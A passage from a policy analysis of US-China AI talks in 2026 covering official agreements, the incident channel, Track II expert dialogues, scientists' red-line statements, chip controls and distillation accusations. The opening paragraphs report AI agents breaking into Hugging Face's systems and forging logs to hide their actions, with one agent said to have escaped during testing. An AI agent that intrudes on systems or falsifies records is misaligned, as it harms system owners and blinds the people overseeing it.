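In another event that July, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, with no terrorists or hostile government involved. Hugging Face is a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. The nearly 700 agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own, ran on OpenAI's models and forged logs to hide what they had done. OpenAI and outside security researchers gave this account in late August, according to *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem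 Post. Reuters also reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents.

In Xiao's slightly different account, a single agent reportedly escaped during testing. Xiao says an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the intrusion, and considers this evidence that international cooperation matters when AI fails unexpectedly.

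The Chinese help was hardly cooperation between governments, because Z.ai had already published its model and nobody needed Beijing's permission to use it. The episode also suggests that restricting open weights to deny AI to third parties could leave defenders without a tool they need.

OpenAI's agents were not third parties in the usual sense, because nobody outside the company had stolen or misused its models. An agreement limited to terrorists and criminals would not have covered the intrusion, but an agreement to report serious incidents might have.

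### From the September agenda to the incident channel

On July 21, Reuters reported that the two governments planned to hold AI talks in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. The talks would cover the risks of frontier models and the tensions caused by competition over them, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Those tensions were growing, with Bessent raising the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies after the release of Kimi K3 and China's commerce ministry accusing the United States of "AI hegemonism".

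On September 5, the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post gave the first details of the agenda. An unnamed source said that Washington wanted the two countries to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, and had suggested asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. The Americans also planned to raise their own grievances, including alleged distillation of American models by Chinese companies, and were worried that China would develop a model as good at hacking as Mythos.

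This agenda was broader than the one Bessent had described in May. A criminal gang, a hostile government or an agent acting on its own could carry out an AI-directed cyberattack. Two of the American concerns, distillation and a Chinese Mythos, were about China itself.

A White House official told Reuters that there was "currently no planned AI-related meeting in mid-September". But officials discussed AI on September 20, during trade talks in the United States. They considered setting up a channel for AI concerns, according to Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026). China's commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House denial may have been accurate in that nobody had scheduled a separate AI meeting.

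*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American negotiators proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a system could cover a terrorist attack that used AI, but it would be used after something had gone wrong, whereas Bessent's May promise was about keeping the models out of the wrong hands.

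Xi arrived at the White House on September 24. The Chinese foreign ministry's September readout, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), quotes him as saying that the two sides can continue their dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". He added that AI "must be kept under human control".

This is the closest Xi has come to Bessent's promise in a meeting with Trump, but it was an offer, since he spoke of what the two sides *can* do. He also did not say whose misuse he meant. This matters because the two governments have used the word against each other. In Geneva the Americans accused China of misusing AI, and Beijing could easily apply the term to American military or intelligence programs, so both can oppose misuse without agreeing on who is guilty of it.

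According to the same readout, Trump said that the two countries should maintain dialogue and strengthen cooperation on AI. But hours before the talks, he had written on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China wanted this too, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice. Stan (2026) notes in *‘Always under human control’* that the White House had still not published a readout the next morning, so for a time the only official version of Trump's remarks on AI came from Beijing.

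The two governments published their lists of results on September 25 and 26, and the lists match closely on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (Stan and ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the American text from the White House fact sheet, and *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the Chinese text.

| | White House | Chinese government |
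| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |
| Third party named | None | None |

"Super intelligence" was Trump's new name for AI in general. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text used "AI". The small difference over dates made it slightly easier for Washington to count an earlier meeting or a conversation between leaders as the next exchange.

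Neither government defined what counts as an incident. The channel could be for accidents such as the Hugging Face intrusion, attacks by criminals, or suspicious activity by one of the two governments. Whether the channel helps against third parties at all will depend on which of these it covers.

The September results named one state, Iran, but only in connection with nuclear weapons, on which American and Chinese interests overlap. No joint statement on AI since 2023 has said that Iran, North Korea or any other state should be denied AI.

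Both governments presented the agreement as limited, but in different ways. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed it but warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### Shenzhen and the missing session

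In a New York speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), another Reuters story, reports these remarks, none of which refers to non-state actors.

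Pre-release testing could still help prevent misuse by third parties, because a laboratory that finds dangerous hacking skills in a new model can delay its release or add safeguards. But Bessent promised only to exchange testing methods, which would not oblige any laboratory to take either step.

Trump and Xi spoke warmly when they met on November 19 at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, but their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control (Xinhua, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*).

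The Shenzhen readout does not include the phrase about misuse and abuse that Xi had used in September. Xi praised cooperation against drug trafficking and online fraud but did not connect these crimes with AI, even though fraud gangs are among the third parties most likely to use it.

Bessent announced the main AI result on CNBC the next day. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. By late November, neither government had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). The Chinese readout includes the general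 phrase about human control but doesn't mention military decisions, so for now the evidence for the agreement is Bessent's account.

It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue. But neither government appears to have announced a separate session between officials, with a list of participants or results. The governments may count the leaders' conversation as the November dialogue, or officials may have met quietly. Neither government has announced that the incident channel is operating.

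Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami. The known agenda is mostly about trade: tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and the future of a tariff truce. Neither government has announced a plan for AI there. The G20 is unlikely to produce new rules on AI, because the United States has asked members to take a hands-off approach to it. Any progress the two leaders make on misuse in Miami will probably come in their own meeting.

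### The record in order

The table includes statements by one government as well as joint ones. Only the joint ones bind both governments, even politically.

| Date | Speaker | Third party named | Commitment made |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oct. 2023 | China, in its AI governance initiative | Terrorists, extremist forces, criminal groups | None with the United States; urged all countries to act |
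| Nov. 1, 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union, at Bletchley | None | To work together on the risks of frontier AI |
| Nov. 15, 2023 | Biden and Xi | None | Government talks on AI |
| May 14, 2024 | American and Chinese delegations, in Geneva | None; Washington complained of misuse by China | None |
| Nov. 16, 2024 | Biden and Xi | None | Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| May 14, 2026 | Bessent | "Nonstate actors" | A protocol on best practices, announced by the American side |
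| May 19, 2026 | Guo | None | A dialogue between the governments |
| July 2026 | Chair of the Shanghai conference | Terrorist, extremist and criminal groups | None with the United States; urged more cooperation |
| Sept. 24, 2026 | Xi | None | None; offered to prevent "misuse and abuse" together |
| Sept. 25–26, 2026 | Both governments | None | A regular dialogue and an incident channel |
| Nov. 10, 2026 | Bessent | None in the reported remarks | To exchange testing practices; repeated the promise of a channel |
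| Nov. 19, 2026 | Xi | None | None; urged coordination on safety and human control |
| Nov. 20, 2026 | Bessent, describing the leaders' agreement | None | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI |

### Why outside misusers slipped down the agenda

American officials changed their emphasis during 2026. In May, Bessent wanted to keep models from non-state actors. By early September, officials were focusing on AI-directed cyberattacks, whoever was behind them, and by the end of the month they were focusing on incidents. In November, Bessent talked about testing, misunderstandings and military decisions. The September agreement was the turning point because it did not name non-state actors, although the two governments could have included them.

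Chinese officials changed their message less. They had been calling for human control since 2023, so the American side moved toward a subject on which China already had a settled position. Xi spoke of both misuse and human control in Shanghai and Washington, but in Shenzhen he dropped misuse and spoke only of safety risks and human control.

The change may be smaller than it looks. Depending on how the governments define an incident, the channel could carry a warning that a terrorist group was using AI to attack a power grid. Bessent also still talked about misuse after Shenzhen. In May he had presented it as a reason to work with China, but by November he was using it to argue that American laboratories had to stay ahead, as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

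The Hugging Face intrusion probably helped make incidents more prominent. OpenAI disclosed its scale about three weeks before the Americans proposed an alert system, and it was a vivid example of AI causing harm without a human attacker. Reuters wrote that such episodes had added urgency to the talks. "It is now or never," Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Reuters.

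Still, the intrusion cannot explain why the two governments were talking, since they had already agreed to a dialogue in May. It also doesn't explain China's interest in human control, which began years earlier. Neither government mentioned Hugging Face in its published results from September, and no official seems to have publicly given the intrusion as the reason for the channel. The evidence for the intrusion's influence is therefore mostly its timing and the interpretations of reporters and analysts.

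Another possible explanation is political. An incident channel is easy for the two governments to accept because it does not require any company to change what it sells or publishes. A serious protocol on non-state actors would soon have raised the question of Chinese open-weight models, and might have required new rules for American companies as well. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions also avoids that problem, since it applies only to armed forces.

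Disagreement about terrorists seems a less likely cause. Xiao considers misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, ahead of malfunctions in AI systems, and suggests starting with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Xiao also criticizes Beijing for not setting out a public agenda for the dialogue, which left the Americans to propose most of the items. When the American emphasis changed, China had made no proposal on terrorists that could have kept the subject under discussion.

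### The debate in Washington

American legislators disagreed over whether to talk to China about AI at all, and the split did not follow party lines. Semafor asked three senators about it after the Beijing summit. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported the administration. He wanted the two leading innovators to discuss limits so that there would be "some kind of international agreement", and thought AI would threaten China as well as the United States. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, said the two most powerful countries needed some basic relationship. He was open to talks but wanted to see the details.

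Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, thought the countries were competing more than cooperating. He doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought the dialogue would likely involve theft of intellectual property.

The danger of theft depends on what the two sides exchange. A warning that an AI system is attacking hospitals need not reveal much about how the system was built. Talks about testing advanced models could reveal more, such as which dangerous tasks American laboratories can and cannot measure. Blumenthal's objection is therefore more serious for the testing discussions that Bessent described in November than for the incident channel.

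His point about trust is harder to answer. The United States did not trust the Soviet Union in 1977 either, but it could check the Soviet warning about South Africa with its own satellites. An AI alert would be similarly useful if it contained evidence the other side could examine. A general assurance that Chinese laboratories were guarding their models against terrorists would be much less useful.

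Views also differed within the administration. Bessent was negotiating a channel and an exchange of testing practices while Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI as it was. Trump's view matters most, and it limits what Bessent can offer. Kratsios supported dialogue but rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control". Lankford's hope for an international agreement could conflict with Kratsios's position, although an arrangement between two governments might satisfy them both.

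Addressing fears that talks would weaken the United States, Bessent told CNBC in May that there would probably be no discussions if China were ahead, and that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance". Lawder also quotes him as saying that the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the arrangements and "then roll those out to the world".

Each side told its own public that the other had entered the talks out of weakness. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators said in July that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, especially after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the Shanghai conference.

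Some evidence supports Bessent's claim, including Lizzi Lee's account of Chinese worries about Mythos and Anthropic's refusal to give a Chinese think tank access to the model, which Semafor reports, citing the New York Times. But China had agreed to talks in 2023, long before Mythos. The two governments also reached their most concrete agreement in September, after Kimi K3 had persuaded many Americans that the gap was closing, so a shrinking lead did not drive either side away.

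Bessent's argument also makes an agreement harder for Beijing to accept, since China has little reason to adopt rules that an American official has presented as a way to export American values. If the US lead is what brings China to the talks, China's interest should fade as its models improve. The Cold War suggests the opposite, since Moscow agreed to nonproliferation only once it had a large arsenal of its own.

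## What American and Chinese experts have said in unofficial talks

In 2026, while the two governments were dropping third parties from their agenda, American and Chinese experts called misuse by non-state actors a good place to start. They had been discussing such misuse in Track II talks for at least two years.

### How the talks work

R. David Edelman, a former White House technology adviser who takes part in a Track II dialogue, argues in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that such talks give governments "total deniability". Governments can adopt ideas from the talks or ignore them. Edelman adds that serving officials have no time for 100-hour discussions or 50-page studies, so they depend on outsiders for some of that work.

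The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing run Edelman's dialogue. It grew out of a conference session on AI at Tsinghua in July 2019. Brookings then approached Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, as Xiao Qian, who was at the session, recalled in Brookings' webinar with both delegations, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). The teams first met that October and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They meet in neutral countries, and two private organizations, the Minderoo Foundation and the Berggruen Institute, have funded the work, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

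Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue for Brookings, said in the webinar that the teams published nothing about it for the first few years. They left time for dinners and private conversations, which Meserole thinks did a lot to build trust. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how AI systems can fail. Meserole believes the memos weakened the argument that military AI should be rushed into use because the other side did not understand the dangers and would not be careful anyway.

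Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designs war games for the dialogue, writes scenarios about an AI accident that either country could have caused. When the experts meet in person, Americans and Chinese play on the same team. Schneider has also found that comparing the scenarios each side proposes shows what each fears most.

The teams also compiled a glossary. CISS had proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and the teams had worked out joint interpretations of 25, according to CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024). Brookings describes the aim as comparing the two governments' definitions rather than merging them. The first six terms the teams discussed in person were mostly military and included "lethality" and "autonomous weapons systems".

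Many participants are close to their governments. Colin Kahl, who has led the American delegation, was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, and Ryan Hass handled China policy in Barack Obama's White House. The Chinese team that CISS listed in 2024 included two retired senior colonels who had worked at the military's National Defense University. It also included an institute director at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which foreign analysts link to China's Ministry of State Security. CISS also mentioned "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified." These participants can probably get ideas to officials quickly, but they may also be repeating what officials already think, and outsiders cannot easily tell when they are.

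Sun Chenghao, a member of the CISS team, and Xu Yanzi complained in China-US Focus in June 2024 that most people at Track II talks on AI came from foreign policy and the military, with few technical specialists or company representatives. More specialists would make the talks better informed but possibly riskier. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* warns that participants could disclose AI capabilities that their governments want to keep secret.

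### From military AI to terrorists

The dialogue began with military AI, but by early 2024 the participants had also agreed that hackers and terrorists might misuse AI. In Dubai in November 2025 they ran an exercise on the threat that non-state actors pose to national security, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). The subject was on the agenda again when more than 40 people met in Munich in February 2026 (CISS, 2026). In March 2026 CISS published a Chinese-language collection of six essays on the subject.

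All this happened before Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, so Mythos did not prompt the experts to take up the subject of non-state actors. It did help put the subject on the agenda of the Beijing summit.

After a separate dialogue on biology in Beijing in November 2025, NTI (an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats) and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association produced a joint text calling for closer cooperation to stop non-state actors from misusing modern biotechnology. They also called for laws requiring companies that make DNA to check both orders and customers. The dialogue's two chairs signed the text, which does not bind either government.

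### Four essays on non-state actors

On January 29, 2026, Brookings published essays by four members of the delegations. Kyle Chan of Brookings wrote the first, and Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings, Qi Haotian of Peking University, and Zheng Lefeng of CISS replied to it.

Chan argues that the two countries can cooperate because each would be protecting itself. Anyone with several hundred dollars can use a frontier model, and Chan worries most that such a person could make a biological weapon. AI might even help spread a pathogen, which is otherwise one of the hardest steps. If only one country's developers block such requests, the attacker can use a model from the other country. Chan calls this problem "safety arbitrage". Common safety rules would help both countries even if they didn't trust each other much. The reasoning is the same as in the supplier model, where one supplier's restraint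 fails if the other releases.

Chan gives another reason to cooperate. A group could attack one country and make the attack appear to come from the other. Both governments would then want a quick way to find out what had happened before either retaliated. This applies to any attacker who might start a war between them, even if only one government considers the attacker a terrorist.

O'Hanlon endorses Chan's proposals but doubts they will be enough. Governments have never agreed on how to verify compliance with the treaty that bans biological weapons, and AI is also hard to inspect. O'Hanlon sees some promise in screening the people who use advanced DNA-making tools, but thinks such efforts are likely to work only if the major powers share a purpose instead of using advanced technologies against each other. O'Hanlon therefore ends the essay by calling for China and Taiwan to find an arrangement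 that both can accept.

O'Hanlon's argument is a serious challenge to Chan's. If O'Hanlon is right, cooperation against terrorists has to wait for progress on the hardest dispute in the US–China relationship. That condition seems too strict, since Washington and Moscow kept meeting about proliferation through the crises of 1983. But they could verify much of what they discussed, and O'Hanlon's doubts about verification are harder to dismiss.

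Qi thinks cooperation is feasible on three conditions. It should focus on specific dangers, such as AI-enabled attacks on hospitals or banks, and avoid arguments about political values. It should start with small steps, so that each side can test the other without exposing much. It should also leave room for economic development, especially in poorer countries.

The third condition follows from Qi's view that a capable model is most harmful when other things have gone wrong too. A biological design tool, for example, becomes much more dangerous if laboratories are poorly supervised and materials cross borders easily. Qi would therefore strengthen institutions and technical safeguards rather than impose "broad limitations on capability diffusion", which could also hold back countries that came late to AI.

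Stopping models from giving instructions for chemical weapons would easily meet Qi's conditions. A ban on publishing the weights of the strongest models might not, because it would take a cheap and useful technology away from many people who mean no harm.

Zheng considers US–China cooperation necessary but "far from sufficient". Nuclear nonproliferation could rely on scarce materials, national controls and a shared rejection of nuclear terrorism, but AI is cheap, easy to copy and already widespread. Attackers would look for the least regulated system anywhere, not just in China or the United States. Zheng rejects comprehensive technology denial and wants governments to focus on preventing the most catastrophic uses, first through understandings between Washington and Beijing and then through the United Nations.

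Zheng still calls for denying non-state actors the most dangerous capabilities and the inputs those capabilities require. But Zheng does not say how a government could do this without restricting the general-purpose models that have them.

The four agree that the danger is real, that the two leading AI powers have a special responsibility, and that cyberattacks and biological weapons deserve early attention. They disagree about how far cooperation can get while relations are bad, and the two Americans differ most sharply on this. The delegations divide by country over how widely to restrict AI. Both Chinese writers object to broad restrictions and raise the interests of other countries, while Chan and O'Hanlon write mainly about what the two powers should do.

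None of the four experts says what to do about open-weight models, although Qi notes that open-source tools cross borders. This is a large omission, because Chan's common rules on what models may answer would do little to stop someone who can remove a model's safeguards. The experts also don't discuss rogue states, and none proposes denying AI to Iran or North Korea. Their agreement therefore covers only terrorism, the easier half of the problem.

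### Xiao Qian's case for starting with misuse

On September 3, 2026, three weeks before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, Xiao published an argument that US–China cooperation on AI should begin with preventing misuse by non-state actors. Xiao divides AI risks into misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, and wider effects on society such as lost jobs. Experts in unofficial talks are already discussing many of the technical questions about misuse, so Xiao considers the main remaining obstacles political.

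To reduce them, Xiao wants both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before they meet, and to stop treating every advance in AI as part of their rivalry. Xiao also wants researchers to be able to attend technical talks without worrying that attending will make later travel harder. Xiao asks for less than O'Hanlon, who wants the great powers to share a purpose, but more than Chan. The request about sanctions would mainly constrain Washington.

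Xiao also expects AI's effects on society to be the least sensitive subject, and so the easiest way to show goodwill. That could tempt the two governments to hold friendly meetings about children and jobs, report progress, and put off discussing misuse.

Governments have struggled to cooperate on cyberattacks, one of Xiao's two starting points. Lu Chuanying, another member of the Chinese team, said in the 2025 webinar that governments had spent years on rules for responsible behavior in cyberspace but could not verify who was following them, so they accused each other of breaking them. The same could happen with efforts against criminals if one government suspects the other of protecting or employing them.

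Biological misuse, the other starting point, may be easier in this respect, because a contagious disease could reach both countries wherever someone released it. According to Edelman, Chinese participants have raised the danger of bioterrorism themselves. But Edelman was unsure whether Trump and Xi could discuss anything so sensitive.

### What the scientists have signed

Computer scientists have their own series of meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and two Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, started it in October 2023. Unlike the Brookings–CISS dialogue, IDAIS meetings usually end with a public statement that participants sign.

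The early statements set limits for AI systems regardless of who used them. In Beijing in 2024, the scientists agreed that no AI should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, and that none should autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses, according to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. In Venice later that year, they added that developers should have to show their national authorities that their systems would not cross such lines (Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reprints the text). A 2025 statement from Shanghai again called for red lines, along with research on AI that is safe by design, as the newsletter *Special Edition* reported.

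The fifth meeting, in London on April 17–19, 2026, was about AI-driven attacks. In a statement, the scientists forecast that within a year non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain some cyberattack capabilities previously limited to states. They wrote that some damage was now likely because preparation had lagged, and that biological misuse was "not far behind". They asked states to recognize a common threat and said that the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reprints the statement in Chinese and English.

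The later release of GLM-5.3's weights supports the forecast about access to the capability, though it doesn't show that terrorists have used it.

The London statement is much more specific about open weights than the Brookings essays are. The signatories want governments and developers to agree on the levels of hacking ability at which a model should be tested before release and, where necessary, delayed. They call for a "legal compact" because they think voluntary promises would not be enough. They consider delays especially important for open-weight models. They also suggest removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data for such models, but admit that this would only slow the spread of the capability.

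Yao and Zhang both signed the London Declaration, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Prominent Chinese scientists have therefore accepted that some open releases should wait. This is a narrower restriction than the broad limits Qi opposes, but it could still affect China's best models. The scientists signed as individuals, however, and their signatures do not bind the companies that publish those models.

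The two language versions define non-state actors differently. The English version defines them as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. The Chinese version defines them in a footnote as actors without government authorization. Neither definition requires a list of terrorist groups, so the scientists avoided the dispute over Uyghur militants. But hackers who secretly work for a government could fall outside both definitions.

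### A search for common ground in documents

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for agreement in what governments and companies had written for audiences at home, rather than in talks between selected experts. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards and reports that companies publish with new models. They read the documents line by line in the original languages and labeled 430 passages by the risk or type of rule discussed. They then graded how closely the two countries agreed on each topic.

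| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing interested groups together |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; poor robustness; systems that are hard to interpret | Testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Controls on inputs; liability; risk assessments; disclosure; pilot projects |

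Agreement was only moderate on dangerous capabilities, the category that includes misuse by third parties. It was stronger on chemical and biological weapons, but the two countries approached even these differently. American documents dealt with uplift, meaning how much AI would add to an attacker's abilities. A Chinese state-linked institute treated hazardous chemicals as forbidden content in its tests, in the same category as gambling and pornography. A model could pass such a test and still help an attacker through answers that look harmless.

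Experts agreed only weakly on controlling inputs, the main approach in nuclear nonproliferation. Experts from both countries worried about the theft of model weights, and Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that officials discuss how to keep advanced AI from non-state actors, perhaps in a special subgroup. Better security against theft would matter less for Chinese open-weight models, because anyone can download their weights.

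These results suggest possible topics for discussion, but they don't measure political will. About 85 percent of the American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from a 2023 order by Biden that Trump has since revoked. The grades depended on the researchers' judgment, although two of them assessed each case separately and then settled their disagreements. Siddiqui also works for the Safe AI Forum, which organizes IDAIS and so has an interest in more dialogue. The researchers note that common ground on a subject does not make it the most valuable one to discuss.

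### Have the unofficial talks influenced the official ones?

The strongest case that the talks influenced governments concerns nuclear weapons. In the 2025 webinar, Kahl said that the Brookings–CISS experts had agreed that humans should control decisions to launch them, and was "proud to say" that Biden and Xi had endorsed the principle in November 2024. Brookings had described the experts' agreement in April 2024, before the two leaders endorsed the principle. But the American government had already adopted it in its 2022 nuclear policy review, so it did not need to learn it from the dialogue. The experts may have shown American officials that Beijing would accept the principle, but Kahl did not claim this, and only officials could confirm it.

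The official talks in Geneva in May 2024 suggest that the unofficial talks had little influence on the two governments. The Brookings team had written that it worked discreetly partly to prepare the governments to deal with each other directly. Yet after nine rounds of unofficial talks, the official delegations were still poorly matched, and Hass, who takes part in the dialogue, called the Geneva meeting "shambolic".

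It is harder to tell whether the unofficial talks influenced policy on non-state actors. The experts held an exercise on attacks by such groups in November 2025 and published their essays in January 2026, and Bessent announced a protocol on non-state actors that May. Zheng had also urged the governments to restart their dialogue in 2026, which they did. But Mythos came between the essays and the announcement and could also have prompted the governments to act, and no official appears to have credited the essays or the exercise.

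The experts seem to have had little control over the official agenda. Zheng wanted the official dialogue to focus on non-state actors, and Xiao gave similar advice in September. Three weeks later, the governments agreed to a dialogue but did not mention these actors. The incident channel resembles the emergency line Chan had proposed, but governments have used hotlines since the Cold War and could easily have thought of one themselves.

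After agreeing on their red lines in Beijing in 2024, IDAIS scientists also presented them directly to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organizers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. That reaction could reflect politeness as easily as agreement, and the account does not name a policy that changed.

Participants and their funders have an incentive to believe that the talks matter, but several participants are modest about them. Xiao said in the webinar that the dialogue had built understanding and trust among the experts, but that tension between the countries had limited its progress and new sanctions had made meetings harder. Edelman said that Track II talks could never claim more access than official talks and should aim to contribute better ideas.

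Most of the effects of these talks are hidden, because the talks are possible only if they can be denied. An official who uses an idea from a private meeting has no reason to say where it came from, and the experts may have agreed not to. Government records or negotiators' testimony could show what effect the talks had, as American records have for many of the Cold War exchanges with Moscow, but historians waited decades for those records.

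## How American efforts to deny AI to China affect cooperation

In September, Xiao asked both governments not to introduce new technology restrictions just before meeting each other. On November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a new American rule took effect that makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad.

The United States wants China's help in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states while it tries to keep the best AI from China. This is the main political difference from the nuclear case. The Soviet Union had been building nuclear weapons for almost two decades when it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the treaty let it keep building them.

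### What the United States withholds

The United States has banned sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China since October 2022, according to Asia Times. In December 2025, Trump signaled that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a less advanced chip. But reportedly none had arrived by May 2026 because the Chinese government was restricting purchases, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Some of China's chip shortage therefore results from its own policy. Lizzi Lee explained in the DigiChina forum that Beijing was debating whether the chips would deepen China's dependence on American technology.

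Chinese companies could also rent computing power in other countries. The November rule is meant to prevent this, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export control office. Sellers now need a license to supply advanced chips to data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or owned by a Chinese parent. They also need one to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. These details come from a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The data center restriction applies to every country under an American arms embargo, which puts China in the same group as Iran and North Korea, rogue states that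 Washington would like China's help against.

China has less access to the best American models too. By July, Project Glasswing had grown to 150 organizations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a Chinese think tank's request for Mythos, according to Brookings. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks sensitive questions about hacking and biology. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to both models for foreigners in general, not just for China, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public altogether. The government later lifted the restrictions on Fable, but in July it still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

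### The distillation dispute

Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, is a common technique. American companies forbid others from using it to copy their models, and American officials call such copying theft. In July, Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Bessent had already raised the possibility of sanctions.

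Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, widened the accusation in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They alleged that Moonshot and five other companies had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly used "transfer stations", resellers that get around the American developers' regional restrictions. China called the accusation "groundless", according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

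Chinese companies probably do distill American models, since three major American developers have reported it themselves. It is less clear how much of China's progress this explains. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, but some of their dates look wrong. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, though GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. Moonshot released Kimi K3 within two months of Fable 5's release, so Fable can only have helped with the later stages of its training.

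In October the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. It also sanctioned five Chinese companies over trade secrets that a former Google engineer allegedly stole (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), rather than over distillation.

### Nonproliferation as containment

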